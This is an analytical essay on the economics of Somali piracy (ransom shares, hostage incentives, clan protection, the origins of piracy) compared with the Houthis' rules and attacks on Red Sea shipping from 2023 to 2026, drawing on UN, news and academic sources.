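The law firms could not recall ever paying a ransom by bank transfer. They withdrew cash, told the banks what it was for, and had it delivered to the ship. A photograph published with Rastello's *Pirates Hauling $400 Million Since '05 Pocket Little of Booty, Report Shows* (Bloomberg, 2013) shows a ransom being parachuted to the tanker *Sirius Star* in January 2009. Once the cash arrived, the pirates brought people on board with machines that detect forged notes. Mwangura said counting two or three million dollars took a while.

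The pirates then shared out the money roughly as follows.

| Who was paid | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| Group of investors | 25–30% of the ransom between them |
| Single financier | 50–75% of the ransom |
| Each man who took part in the hijacking | $30,000–$75,000, less debts and fines |
| First man aboard, or a man with his own weapon or ladder | Bonus of up to $10,000 |
| Negotiator | $10,000–$20,000 |
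| Local suppliers | What the pirates owed them, with up to 100% interest |

These figures come from the World Bank study. Rastello correctly gives the ordinary pirate's pay as 1% to 2.5% of an average ransom, while the study has 0.01% to 0.025% because of a misplaced decimal point.

One former pirate's account fits this pattern. His group collected $2.5 million, of which the investor took about $800,000 and the pirate took $40,000. He spent $10,000 on a car and $10,000 on enjoying himself in Garowe, Puntland's capital. He lent the other $20,000 to a friend, who put it into another hijacking, which failed.

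Although ordinary pirates earned much less than the financiers, they were well paid by local standards. Average income in Somalia was about $284 a year, so even $30,000 before deductions was more than the average Somali would earn in 100 years. The pirates the researchers interviewed said plainly that they had done it for the money.

### Live hostages and kept promises

The pirates received the ransom before they released the ship, so they could have kept both and demanded more. Some ransom contracts were in writing by 2011, but no court would have enforced them against the pirates.

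The pirates usually released a ship once they were paid, because the next owner would hear about it if they did not. An owner willing to pay $4 million for a guaranteed release should offer no more than $2.4 million if only 60% of those who paid got their ships back. A group planning just one hijacking could ignore this, but financiers who funded several and negotiators who lived off such deals could not. Keeping a ship after payment would also have meant guarding it and feeding its crew for longer, in the hope that an owner who had just been cheated would pay again.

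Living hostages were valuable for similar reasons. Dead sailors were no use in a negotiation, and a live crew made it dangerous to storm the ship. The fine for mistreating hostages suggests that some organisers understood this. But the fine was $5,000, only a sixth of the lowest reported pay, and the groups probably introduced it because some of their men were mistreating hostages.

The pirates also had a reason to be cruel. A threat to kill the crew speeds up payment only if the owner and the families believe it, and violence makes it more believable. When an American court gave the pirate negotiator Mohammad Saaili Shibin a dozen life sentences in 2012, the prosecutor, Neil MacBride, said the case had shown that pirates would torture and ultimately kill hostages for money. The economics of ransom gave crews some protection but did not guarantee decent treatment or even survival.

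### The six ships seized in 2026

The dates of the six seizures below come from ABC News' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026), an Associated Press report.

| Ship | Seized | Outcome | Evidence of a ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honour 25* | 21 April | Puntland police retook it on 29 September; five crew died | Unconfirmed demand for $3 million |
| *Sward* | 26 April | Pirates left on 11 September | Security sources say someone paid, but not how much |
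| *Eureka* | 2 May | Pirates ran it aground and left on 29 September | A deal fell through in June; no report of a later payment |
| *Asana* | 17 July | Pirates still held it at the end of November | None reported |
| *Lutuf* | 17 August | Free by the end of August | Security sources say $2.5 million; the federal government credits military pressure |
| *Sibu 1* | 20 August | Puntland police retook it on 25 September | None reported |

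Someone probably paid for the release of the *Lutuf* and the *Sward*. The evidence comes from anonymous Puntland security sources who spoke to AFP, and Geo News carried their account. One source said the pirates holding the *Sward* had received money, and two others confirmed the details of the release. The pirates went ashore near Garacad, where vehicles were waiting, and left the crew on the ship. EUNAVFOR reports only that the pirates abandoned the vessel. They had held it for four and a half months and nobody was attacking them, so they probably wouldn't have given it up without payment.

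The case of the *Lutuf* is less clear. Somalia's federal government says that the Turkish navy and Somali forces freed it by killing 14 pirates and destroying four of their boats. Puntland was in open conflict with the federal government that summer, so Puntland's officials had a motive to discredit this account.

Both accounts may be true. Puntland complained of air strikes near Garacad on 18 and 20 August, which supports the claim of military pressure, but a group under attack could still have demanded money to leave. If the figure of $2.5 million is right, it was a large ransom for a ship held for less than two weeks with ten people on board. The Maritime Executive's *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months* describes a ship, probably the *Lutuf*, as carrying military equipment, and whoever wanted that equipment back may have paid more to get it quickly.

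The same sources said the pirates got $40,000 for the two Iranian fishing boats together. The pirates had much the same power over these crews as over the one ransomed for $2.5 million, so the difference shows how closely a ransom depends on what the buyer can pay.

#### The *Honour 25*

The *Honour 25* was a small tanker taking oil products to Mogadishu with 17 crew. The pirates reportedly demanded a $3 million ransom. Its 18,500 barrels were worth less than $2 million at $100 a barrel, so the owner may have been unable or unwilling to pay anything close to that. Pakistan, where many of the crew came from, tried to secure their release through diplomacy. After five months, there was still no deal.

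On 29 September the Puntland Maritime Police Force stormed the ship. Three Pakistanis, an Indian and a sailor from Myanmar died. The police said the pirates had killed them, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Police in Somalia say pirates killed 5 crew members* (2026). Pakistan's foreign ministry said they died "during the operation" to recover the ship. EUNAVFOR, citing official sources, also lists the deaths as a result of the operation. In these statements, neither the ministry nor EUNAVFOR said who fired the shots.

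The police had an obvious reason to blame the pirates. But the pirates might have killed hostages once they knew there would be no ransom, since the crew was then of no value to them. Either way, the raid was far more dangerous for the hostages than the five months of waiting had been. Police detained 16 suspects, and at least 11 others escaped.

Four days earlier, the same force had retaken the *Sibu 1* without losing any of the ship's crew. Nobody could have known in advance which raid would go wrong, so an owner might reasonably prefer to pay the ransom.

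#### The *Eureka*

Pirates boarded the *Eureka* while it was anchored off a Yemeni port, and took eight Egyptians and four Indians hostage. In June, relatives of a captured tanker crew with the same numbers and nationalities described the negotiation in Garowe Online's *Somalia* (2026). The two sides had agreed on a sum, but technical problems delayed the transfer. The owner asked for more time. The pirates refused, threatened to kill the crew and talked of moving some of them to the mountains.

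Sayed Al-Shadhali, who heads an Egyptian federation of ship's officers, thought the threats were meant to speed up the payment. He saw no sign that the pirates planned to carry them out immediately, and nobody killed the crew. The pirates may have believed that the owner was stalling. Pirates can't tell a slow bank transfer from a deliberate delay, which is a good reason to pay them in cash. Maritime security experts told Garowe Online that these hijackers did not resemble the professional networks of earlier years.

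The pirates ran the *Eureka* aground and abandoned it on 29 September, the day of the raid on the *Honour 25*. They probably feared they would be raided next. Egypt's foreign minister had also held talks with Somali and Yemeni officials before the crew went free, according to The National's *Eight Egyptians held captive by pirates off Somalia freed after months-long ordeal* (2026).

The pirates may have left with money from the ship's cargo, about 2,800 tonnes of diesel. *Daily Somalia* (Lavrentyeva, 2026), a short Russian news item that relays a Somali outlet, reports that much of the diesel had been pumped out and sold. This is thin evidence, but if the report is true, the pirates had a second way to make money from the ship and could afford to turn down a low offer for the crew.

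#### Poorer owners, smaller ransoms

In 2011 the average ransom was $5.04 million, twice the largest sum reported for a ship in 2026. The pirates have recently been catching small ships, often with obscure owners. The *Asana* had no confirmed flag, and Reuters could not reach its operator. The *Sibu 1* had been under American sanctions since December 2025 for allegedly carrying Iranian oil products, according to *US-sanctioned oil tanker Sibu 1 rescued from Somali pirates* (2026). The sanctions may have made it hard to find a bank or an insurer willing to handle a ransom. Such ships may be easier to capture because their owners spend less on guards, but owners that short of money probably cannot pay a large ransom.

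## Why both groups needed territory ashore

Both groups needed sanctuary, meaning territory where an attacker can keep people, weapons and captured assets out of its opponents' reach. Somali pirates could not keep a tanker on the open sea for months while they negotiated, and the Houthis could not assemble missiles there. Researchers disagree about whether the pirates needed a lawless coast or one where somebody kept order.

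### Piracy and local order

Somalia had no effective central government after 1991, and many people blamed piracy on the resulting anarchy. Percy and Shortland (2009), in *The Pirates of Somalia*, argued that disorder could also hurt pirates, because hostages need food and guards, and fighting ashore makes both more expensive. They tested this on the International Maritime Bureau's monthly records of attacks from January 2000 to June 2009.

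Somalia had almost no statistics on its own civil war. One standard dataset put deaths for 1993 and 1994 at between 25 and 6,000, and had no figures for most of the following decade. Percy and Shortland instead used records from an aid-funded agency that was trying to revive Somalia's 52 pre-war weather stations. The agency hired local people to read a rain gauge each day and post a report once a month. Percy and Shortland used the share of stations under contract as a rough measure of how easily people could make and keep agreements. They used the number that sent no report as a measure of fighting, because staff generally stopped reporting when they had fled or could not leave home.

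Attacks rose when more stations were under contract and fell when more stations went silent. In the Gulf of Aden alone, attacks were still linked to fighting but no longer to contracts. Successful hijackings also led to more attacks four months later, roughly the time it took to collect a ransom and buy new boats and weapons.

The rain gauges are an ingenious but crude measure. The agency was rebuilding its network in the same years that piracy was growing, so part of the link with contracts may be coincidence. Percy and Shortland themselves mention another possible explanation for the link with fighting. Warlords had a limited supply of weapons and may have needed their armed men for battles on land. Piracy would then fall in wartime even if the anchorages remained safe.

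### The pause in 2006

Pirates from central Somalia stopped attacking ships for several months in 2006, the year the Islamic Courts took over much of the south. The Courts' fighters captured the pirate base of Harardhere on 12 August and the port of Hobyo three days later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Somalia's Islamists Attempt to Rein in Pirates*. Marchal's *Somali Piracy* reports that one of the Courts' leaders allegedly turned down more than $1 million to tolerate piracy. Shortland cited the pause in The Global Observatory's *In Somalia, Political Stability Benefits Pirates* as evidence that upheaval on land is bad for piracy. While the Courts were fighting for the anchorages, pirates would have found it hard to supply their hostages and keep rival gangs away.

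The dates do not fit this explanation well. *Bloodshed and Breaking Wave* (Westberg, 2015), which draws on interviews in the coastal villages, found that attacks from the area had ended by May. Two local clans had signed a ceasefire in February. When the Courts' fighters reached Hobyo, they talked to the elders and entered without a battle. Pirates from Hobyo were back at sea on 1 November, before Ethiopian troops drove the Courts out at the end of December.

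Percy and Shortland's model treats June to December 2006 as the period of the Courts' rule, so its estimate of the Courts' effect includes a lull that had already begun. The south-west monsoon may explain part of the summer lull, since they also found that pirates were less likely to attack on any given day during the monsoon, from June to August. But it cannot explain why the pirates stayed ashore in September and October. The Courts probably did not start the lull, though they may have prolonged it.

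### Pirates and their protectors

Shortland and the criminologist Federico Varese later studied who provided the order that pirates relied on. *Protector's Choice* (Shortland and Varese, 2014) applies a theory from the study of mafias, which separates the people who commit crimes from the people who sell them protection. On the Somali coast, the protectors were clans, warlords and religious groups.

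Shortland (2014) explains in *Explaining the Economic Geography of Somali Piracy* that a protector stops other criminals from stealing the loot, settles disputes and enforces bargains. Pirates and their investors care most about still having a claim on the ransom after two years of talks. The shipowner depends on the protector too, because it is pointless to pay for a ship that another gang may seize on its way out.

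An earlier working paper by Shortland and Varese (2012), *The Business of Pirate Protection*, studied how this worked using maps of hijacked ships' routes, interviews and Somali press reports. Pirates did not seize hijacked ships from one another, even though the ships often passed through the waters of several clans. Shortland and Varese attribute this to the clan elders, who already had ways of settling business between clans.

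The University of Oxford's *Study pinpoints where and why only parts of Somalia protect the pirates* (2014) describes a map of where pirates moored hijacked ships between 2005 and 2012, based on World Bank data from local interviews. The anchorages were mostly on disputed stretches of the coast of Puntland and central Somalia, cut off from trade routes. No hijacking report mentioned the major ports of Berbera, Mogadishu or Kismayo. Interviews can miss some anchorages, but they are unlikely to miss a captured merchant ship in a busy harbour, where it would be hard to hide.

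Pirates are bad for a port's other business. They frighten off trading boats from Yemen and India, which raises prices and costs local fishermen their customers, as The Conversation's *Want to stop Somali piracy?* points out. Suppose a clan leader collects *T* a year in taxes on trade and would lose a fraction *d* of it by letting pirates in. If the pirates pay *F* a year and cause other costs of *k*, such as feuds and air raids, sheltering them is worthwhile only when

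*F* > *dT* + *k*

If a leader collected $4 million in trade taxes and would lose half of them by hosting pirates, the pirates would have to pay more than $2 million plus the leader's other costs, *k*. In a village with no trade to tax, they would only have to cover *k*.

Al-Shabaab, the Somali affiliate of al-Qaeda, opposed piracy in one town but allowed it in another. The Islamists who ruled Kismayo for years never tolerated piracy, which they said their religion forbade. But when Islamist militias took over Harardhere in 2010, al-Shabaab's local representative let the pirates continue in return for a "development fee" on ransoms. Harardhere had no road to a market and little trade to tax, so money probably explains the difference.

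People commonly associated the port of Bosaso, in Puntland, with piracy from 2005 to 2008. After a ban on Somali livestock exports ended in 2009, customs duties became an important part of local government revenue, and the city's leaders freed hostages and imprisoned pirates. This fits the theory, but trade may not be the only cause, since foreign governments were also putting heavy pressure on Puntland at about that time.

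The Oxford summary compares al-Shabaab's income from taxes and extortion, $70 million to $100 million a year, with ransoms that averaged about $50 million a year from 2008 to 2012. That average seems too low, since pirates collected more than $151 million in 2011 alone. The comparison also doesn't apply to a village elder, who could expect only part of any ransom and had no chance of collecting al-Shabaab's taxes.

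The map of anchorages also suggests that pirates could operate without peace across the region. Many anchorages were in territory that clans and Islamist militias were fighting over, and piracy increased when control was in dispute or an election was coming, because local leaders then needed cash. The pirates often left their ships where they were during battles ashore. They did not much care who won, because any winner would accept their money. But they did need someone at the anchorage who would keep a bargain.

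### Why organised piracy began in 2005

Trade taxes help to explain where pirates kept their ships, but not why organised piracy began in 2005 or why it began at Harardhere. The collapse of the Somali state probably made piracy possible by removing the police and coastguards who might have stopped it, but it came much too early to explain the 2005 start. Westberg counts 34 hijackings from 1991 to 2004, and about as many from 2005 to 2007. The collapse also does not explain why piracy began at Harardhere, because most of the ungoverned coast never sheltered pirates.

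#### Illegal fishing and unemployed coastguards

Marchal gives more weight to foreign trawlers, which moved into Somali waters after 1991. Coastal communities hired militias to seize the trawlers and collect fines, and the militias learned that they could capture other ships in much the same way. Two security companies later taught Puntland's coastguards to use satellite navigation and board ships. About 1,500 of these men lost their jobs, and some joined the pirates.

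Westberg accepts that the illegal fishing happened but doubts that it created the pirate groups. Only 11 of the 34 vessels hijacked before 2005 were trawlers, and few pirates came from the villages around Cape Guardafui, beside the richest fishing grounds. Marchal also says that gangs fled Puntland for Harardhere in 2004 and brought their skills with them, but Westberg found no recorded attacks off central Somalia in 2003 or 2004. In Puntland, where the coastguards had worked, hijackings remained sporadic until 2007.

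The early pirates used the fishing grievance to justify their attacks. In June 2005 a group from Harardhere captured the *Semlow*, a ship carrying UN food aid. The group's leader, Mohamed Abdi Hassan, known as Afweyne, said his men were defending Somali waters against illegal fishing and toxic waste. They then released the ship for $100,000.

#### The tsunami and the clan war

Poverty alone cannot explain the timing either, because Somalia had been poor long before 2005. Westberg points to the sudden losses caused by the Indian Ocean tsunami, which struck the coast from Harardhere up to Ras Hafun, near the tip of the Horn, on 26 December 2004. In the north-east it destroyed 630 fishing vessels and 80% of all fishing gear. Loans rose from 8% of income in the coastal communities before the tsunami to 55% afterwards.

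An informant in Harardhere told Westberg that Afweyne had been a shareholder in a fishing and livestock company that owned several boats and protected its property with armed trucks. After the company lost much of its fishing equipment in 2005, its shareholders formed the first pirate group. This is one person's account, but it would explain why pirate expeditions had shareholders, as many fishing companies did. Percy and Shortland found some sign that attacks increased when the rains failed, which suggests that hardship pushed men into piracy.

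The tsunami struck during a war between the Suleiman clan, which dominated Harardhere, and the Sa'ad clan, which made up most of Hobyo's permanent population. The war had begun as a quarrel over water in a drought. By January 2006 the fighting had killed 300 to 400 people. It cut the two villages off from the only major road through central Somalia and kept tsunami aid from reaching them. The first pirate attack coincided with one of the deadliest battles.

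Westberg's evidence shows that organised piracy in central Somalia began during the worst violence the area had seen since 1991 and stopped a few months after the ceasefire. This timing makes it very hard to believe earlier studies, including Percy and Shortland's, that linked the outbreak of piracy to the area's stability.

But a beach can be safe even when the region around it is at war. Afweyne's group anchored its ships at two fishing camps near Harardhere, in an area that its members' clan dominated, and the company behind it already had armed trucks. The rain gauges could not have detected this, because they measured conditions across much of the country rather than at the anchorages. The war and the tsunami help to explain why men turned to piracy, but they were able to hold captured ships because they had local control.

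#### Puntland's unpaid police

Puntland became a major base for pirates only in late 2007 and 2008. In April 2008 its government stopped paying its security forces, and its control shrank to the main road between Galkaayo and Bosaso. Piracy surged that year, which suggests that the government's weakness contributed, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Unpaid police probably made piracy easier in 2008, but they did not start it. Order had broken down before the wages stopped. Puntland's police recorded 92 car hijackings in 2006, 172 in 2007 and 180 in 2008, so nearly all of the increase came while the police were still being paid. Westberg blames the breakdown on the cost of a conflict with neighbouring Somaliland, the arrival of tens of thousands of people fleeing the war in Mogadishu, and very high inflation.

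The history of the village of Eyl also suggests that local leaders still had a choice. Eyl was known as the pirate capital in 2008, and by most accounts pirate money helped pay for the election campaign of Abdirahman Farole, who was from Eyl. The village cleared its anchorage in 2009, shortly after Farole became Puntland's president. He repeatedly asked foreign governments for a road from Eyl to Puntland's capital, which would have given the village a better way to make money.

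### The Houthis as their own protectors

The Houthis govern the coast they attack from, so they do not need to pay a protector. They recruit from the population they rule and collect duties on goods imported through Hodeidah. They can keep truck-mounted missile launchers inland, among hills or buildings, and drive them out to fire.

The Houthis also make money from fuel. *Looking West* (Horton, 2024), an article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US Military Academy, describes fuel smuggling and sales as vital both to the Houthis' revenue and to the patronage that keeps them in power. It also describes drones and missiles as the group's top priority. A Somali clan leader near an anchorage had to choose between taxing traders and sheltering pirates, whereas the Houthis rule territory where they tax trade while also threatening it themselves.

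By Shortland and Varese's reasoning, the Houthis should be reluctant to attack ships because they could lose the taxes they collect on trade. They attack anyway, partly because they control both the port and the missile crews, so they can tell their fighters to spare the ships that bring them food and fuel. They also want things that customs duties cannot buy, such as concessions from Saudi Arabia, and may accept a loss of revenue to get them.

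Iranian support helped turn the Houthis from a highland militia into a force that can disrupt shipping and hit Saudi oil and gas facilities, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026). But they no longer rely only on finished weapons from abroad. A UN panel of experts told the Security Council that the Houthis have been expanding their own arms industry since 2018 and 2019. Khabar News Agency, a Yemeni outlet hostile to the Houthis, summarises the findings in *UN Panel of Experts Report* (2026).

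The Houthis assemble drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Yemen from imported parts. Many of the parts are commercial goods, including electric motors, batteries, sensors, satellite navigation units and flight controllers based on Pixhawk, a design that civilian drones also use. Acids, oxidisers and metal powders with legitimate industrial uses can go into explosives and rocket fuel. Customs categories are often too broad to distinguish a military shipment from a civilian one.

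To look for warning signs, the panel compared Yemen's imports of dual-use goods in 2014 and 2024. It cautioned that changes in these figures do not prove military use or show who received the goods. A country of Yemen's size imports batteries and chemicals for many reasons, which also makes the supply hard to stop, because blocking every dual-use part would mean blocking much of Yemen's civilian trade.

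Assembling weapons takes workshops, storage and skilled people who can work in one place for a long time. The Houthis have more territory for this than they did a year ago. In November 2026 they were still gaining ground, and *Explainer-Untangling Yemen's complex civil war* (McDowall, 2026) reported fears that they would attack Aden, the government's temporary capital and a port on the gulf.

### Dealings across the Gulf of Aden

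Smuggling is one reason the Houthis seek partners in Somalia. Horton reports that they want money and supplies that do not depend on Iran, and have deepened their ties with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which introduced them to al-Shabaab. Both groups now help them move goods into and out of Yemen. Shared faith is unlikely to be the attraction, since the Houthis are Zaydi Shia and al-Shabaab is a Sunni jihadist group. According to a Century Foundation report quoted in The National's *Houthis grow smuggling networks in African conflicts* (2026), the Houthis can offer "arms, technology, know-how, supply chains and access to Iran".

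UN experts confirmed some of these contacts in a February 2025 report, which found that Houthi and al-Shabaab representatives met at least twice in Somalia, in July and September 2024 (Bojang, *Houthi partnership with Al‑Shabaab reshapes security in East Africa*). The Houthis also supplied al-Shabaab with sophisticated arms and technical instruction from June to September 2024, according to the UN (Garowe Online, *Houthis Reportedly Train Al-Shabaab Members in Yemen*).

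*From Spoke to Hub* (Salisbury, 2026), the Century Foundation report, describes how the training may have worked. In the autumn of 2024, security forces in the Yemeni port of Mukalla detained a Somali man, Ahmed Elmi Samatar. Under interrogation, he confessed that he was a go-between for the two groups. He said he had arranged travel to Houthi camps for as many as 400 Somalis that year and had helped Houthi engineers reach Jilib, a town in southern Somalia. A confession to the Houthis' enemies is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with what the UN found.

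The link to piracy is less certain. Bojang cites experts who say that the Houthis promised al-Shabaab weapons and expertise in return for more hijackings off Somalia. Al-Shabaab had taken a share of ransoms at Harardhere, so it might have been interested in such a deal. But the UN confirmed meetings, weapons and training involving al-Shabaab, not the pirate gangs, and the pirates of 2026 held their ships off Puntland, far from Jilib. The Houthis have probably gained a smuggling partner in Somalia, but it is much less clear that they have gained any influence over the pirates.

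### What keeping a ship requires

Both groups needed a place on land to work from, a steady supply of weapons and fuel, and enough discipline that their armed men followed orders and did not fight each other. A pirate expedition could meet these needs with a beach, $30,000 and a few men who trusted their leader. The Houthis had to meet them on the scale of a government, because they had to keep making weapons for years.

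To keep a captured ship, the pirates also needed sheltered water, guards, food for the crew and a protector who would still respect their claim months later. They had to hold the ship where negotiators and a delivery of cash could reach it, which made it easy for their enemies to find. In September 2026, Puntland's police recaptured two ships held like this, and the pirates lost everything they had spent on those hijackings. The Houthis, by contrast, can lose a launcher and fire another missile from somewhere else.

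Like the pirates, the Houthis had to guard a ship and feed its crew after they seized the *Galaxy Leader* in 2023. They did this for more than a year, which was easier for them because they already controlled a coast with ports. When they fired on other ships, they didn't have to bring back a ship or feed a crew.

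## How the Houthis decided who could pass through the Red Sea

The Houthis could fire missiles at almost any ship in the southern Red Sea. But some ships were bringing food and fuel to the Houthis' own ports, and others belonged to countries the Houthis had no quarrel with. From November 2023 the Houthis announced which ships they would attack, and over the next two years they changed the rules repeatedly. They also set up an office to explain the rules to shipowners.

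### The seizure of the *Galaxy Leader*

The campaign began on 19 November 2023, when Houthi commandos landed by helicopter on the *Galaxy Leader*, a car carrier sailing through the Red Sea that the Houthis regarded as Israeli. They seized the ship and its multinational crew of 25. Experts cited in the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen's *Final report* (2024) said that landing on a moving ship takes special training. The commandos used techniques that the panel had not seen from the Houthis before, and the panel did not rule out that foreign instructors had trained them.

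Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political council, said the next day that Houthi leaders had decided on the attack themselves, although Iran had guided the wider alliance they belonged to. He had an obvious motive to play down Iran's part.

The Houthis held the crew for 14 months, then released them through Omani mediation on 22 January 2025, three days after a ceasefire began in Gaza. The release coincided with Hamas's release of hostages in Gaza, and representatives of both movements described the releases as coordinated, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen's *Final report* (2025). Somali pirates would have freed the crew for a ransom from the ship's owner, but the Houthis tied the release to the war.

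### How the rules widened

At first the Houthis threatened ships with links to Israel. On 9 December 2023 they extended the threat to any ship bound for an Israeli port, whoever owned it. In February 2024, after American and British air strikes on Yemen, they told shipping firms and insurers that they had also banned ships with American or British owners or flags, as Saul and Carsten reported for Reuters. From 24 May 2024, in response to Israel's offensive in Rafah, they threatened every ship of any company that had ties to Israel or carried goods there.

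A ship's flag is easy to check, and its port calls can be traced through its transponder signals, but its real owner may be hidden behind several companies. Under the May 2024 rule, a ship that had never been near Israel could become a target because another ship in the same fleet had sailed there.

Threatening whole fleets gave the Houthis more leverage over shipping companies. Suppose a company makes *n* voyages a month through the strait and earns *V* from its trade with Israel. As before, *D* is the extra cost of the detour, *p* the chance of a successful attack on a banned ship, and *L* the loss if that happens. If the Houthis ban the whole fleet, and ships outside the ban are safe, the company should give up the Israeli trade when

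*n* × min(*D*, *pL*) > *V*

With 20 voyages a month and a cost of $1 million for each, from the detour or the risk, the company would need to earn more than $20 million a month in Israel to justify staying. If the ban covered only the ships that went to Israel, the company could keep a few ships for that trade and send the rest through the strait as usual. But the threat didn't work on a company that already sent all its ships round Africa, because it had no voyages through the strait to lose. By frightening so many container lines out of the Red Sea, the Houthis had given up much of their power to make those lines drop Israel.

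The Houthis narrowed the ban after the Gaza ceasefire of January 2025, then widened it again when the war resumed. In March they said they would target ships that were wholly Israeli-owned or flew the Israeli flag. S&P Global reported that the security consultancy Ambrey called this announcement "ambiguous" because it left unclear whether ships with Israeli managers or part-owners were safe. On 20 May the Houthis banned ships linked to trade with the Israeli port of Haifa, including sister ships under the same owner or manager. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval office that advises merchant ships, warned that any level of ownership could count as a link, "at Houthi discretion" (JMIC (2025)).

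On 27 July 2025 the Houthis again warned companies against using Israeli ports. They later imposed what they called sanctions on 64 companies, after sending them "prepenalty notices", according to the shipping publisher Riviera. Infomarine's *Houthis sanction 64 shipowners for trading with Israel* reported that the sanctions covered each company's entire fleet. The Houthis also warned shipowners against dealing, even through third parties, with any of 15 aerospace and defence firms, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin (Cargo Insights).

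### The Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center

The Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center (HOCC) sent these notices. The Houthis created it on 17 February 2024 under Mahdi al-Mashat, the president of their supreme political council. Despite its name, much of its work was telling companies which ships the Houthis would attack. The UN panel obtained three messages in which the HOCC told companies to keep out of the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean or become targets.

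At the end of the first phase of the campaign, the Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center (HOCC) issued a notice titled *Stopping the sanctions imposed on vessels listed on the ban lists* (2025). It emailed the notice on 19 January to shipowners, managers, insurers, seamen's unions, government maritime authorities and news agencies, and copied its own "compliance" address. The HOCC's addresses end in ".gov.ye", like those of any Yemeni ministry, because the Houthis control Yemen's internet domain.

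The email lists four classes of banned ship:

- A: ships wholly or partly owned by Israelis, or flying the Israeli flag
- B: ships managed or operated by Israelis
- C: ships heading to Israeli ports
- D: ships with American or British owners or flags

It then lifts the ban on all of them except ships that are wholly Israeli-owned or Israeli-flagged. The HOCC promised to lift the ban on those ships once both sides had carried out every phase of the Gaza ceasefire. It also threatened to reinstate the ban against the United States, Britain or Israel if any of them attacked Yemen.

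The Houthis then left merchant ships alone for months, even while American aircraft were bombing them that spring. At the end of May 2025, JMIC reported that more than 190 days had passed without an attack on a merchant vessel in the Red Sea or the Gulf of Aden. The ceasefire cannot have started the lull, which began in November 2024, two months before the email. But the Houthis could evidently go a long time without attacking merchant ships, which mattered to any owner deciding whether to trust them.

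Missiles can frighten shipowners, but owners also need to know how to avoid being attacked, which they can learn from the HOCC. The Houthis used the office again in 2026, when it emailed companies a ban on loading or discharging at Saudi ports, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Threaten Targeted Attacks on Shipping Companies Visiting Saudi Ports* (2026).

### Finding, warning and attacking a ship

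To apply their rules, the Houthis had to match a ship at sea with its owner, manager and recent voyages. The ship's transponder signal identified it, so they could look it up in shipping records. In August 2025, JMIC (2025) advised companies to check the same facts by reviewing their own corporate structure and past port calls for links that might put a ship at risk.

Turning off the transponder did not always protect a ship. About a third of the attacks up to July 2024 were in the Gulf of Aden, beyond the Houthis' radar coverage and line of sight, and many of the ships they targeted there had switched off their transponders. The UN panel took this as a sign that someone outside Yemen was helping the Houthis find ships. In October 2024 JMIC also advised ships to consider changing their usual movements. It estimated that Houthi missiles could reach about 1,700 kilometres and drones about 1,500,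 based on the most distant attacks it had identified (JMIC, 2024).

The Houthis warned some ships by radio. On 24 May 2025 they told the *Dark Ocean*, a small container ship, not to enter the port of Aden, which Yemen's recognised government held. The ship went to Djibouti instead. A month later the *Kota Naluri* received a similar warning, ignored it and unloaded its cargo as planned. The UN panel verified recordings of both exchanges. These warnings had more to do with Yemen's civil war than with Gaza, so the Houthis were also using their power over shipping against their rivals at home.

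In a typical attack, men in fishing skiffs or purpose-built boats approached or surrounded the ship and fired rockets, small arms and grenades. Explosive drones flew at the ship at the same time, and then missiles or other projectiles struck it. In October 2024, the Houthis also used a boat loaded with explosives against the tanker *Cordelia Moon*.

On 21 August 2024, the Houthis used several of these weapons against the *Sounion*, a Greek-flagged tanker. Small boats and a drone boat took part, and two projectiles struck the ship, followed by a third. They damaged the engine compartment and started a fire, according to JMIC (2024). After the crew abandoned the ship, the Houthis attacked it again. By returning to a ship that could no longer move, they could do far more damage than with a single missile.

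### The *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*

The Houthis ended their long pause with the two most destructive attacks of the campaign, on the bulk carriers *Magic Seas* and *Eternity C*. Both ships flew the Liberian flag and had Greek operators. The Houthis attacked the *Magic Seas* on 6 July 2025. All 22 crew members abandoned ship and reached safety, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The Houthis then attacked the empty ship again, as they had done with the *Sounion*, and this time the ship sank.

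On 7 July they attacked the *Eternity C*. Greece's delegate told the UN Security Council that both ships came under prolonged attack with drones, anti-ship missiles and rocket-propelled grenades (United Nations). The *Eternity C* sank too, but its crew fared much worse. Greece said three seafarers died, while the American ambassador, Dorothy Shea, told the Council that at least four had. Shea also accused the Houthis of obstructing the rescue and kidnapping at least 11 of the crew (Israel National News). The UN panel later put the number detained at 10.

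The rule on Haifa that the Houthis had announced in May covered sister ships, so sending one ship to Israel could put the owner's other ships in danger. The crews of those ships might not know about the voyage.

The attacks did not drive away the ships that were still using the strait. Ships made 232 passages in the week to 6 July, and traffic then continued much as before, according to Lloyd's List (2025), a shipping newspaper. Traffic had not fallen much after the Houthis sank the *Tutor* in June 2024 either. The number of passages rose from about 950 in July 2025 to 1,044 in August (PortNews, 2025). Most of the easily frightened owners had left long before. Those who remained probably believed the rules did not cover them, or had already decided to accept the danger.

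### How few ships the Houthis hit

Counts of the attacks differ because they cover different periods and kinds of incident. The UN panel counted at least 134 between 15 November 2023 and 31 July 2024, including attacks on warships. JMIC (2026) lists 119 Houthi-related incidents involving merchant ships between November 2023 and February 2026, including missiles that missed and suspicious approaches. Lloyd's List counted 99 attacks and hijackings from November 2023 to the end of the campaign, according to Maritime Professional's *Suez Canal Rebound Muted Despite Houthi Attack Stoppage* (2026).

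JMIC's total had reached 113 by January 2025, so Eiran's figure of 113 attacked ships probably includes near misses as well.

JMIC's chart of all 97 incidents up to the end of August 2024 shows that fewer than half damaged a ship. Six ships suffered serious damage and 37 suffered minor damage. Another 42 attacks missed or failed to reach the ship. The rest were four hijackings, some of which Somali pirates may have carried out, and eight suspicious approaches.

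The Houthis sank four ships over the whole campaign, two of them in July 2025. The other two were the *Tutor* and the *Rubymar*, which was carrying 22,000 tonnes of ammonium phosphate when they hit it in February 2024. JMIC's monthly figures add up to nine deaths: three in March 2024, one in June 2024, four in July 2025 and one in September 2025. The March deaths were on the *True Confidence*, which the Houthis hit south-west of Aden.

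Lloyd's List has published counts of cargo ships passing through the strait for some of these months, which can be used to estimate how often a passage led to an incident.

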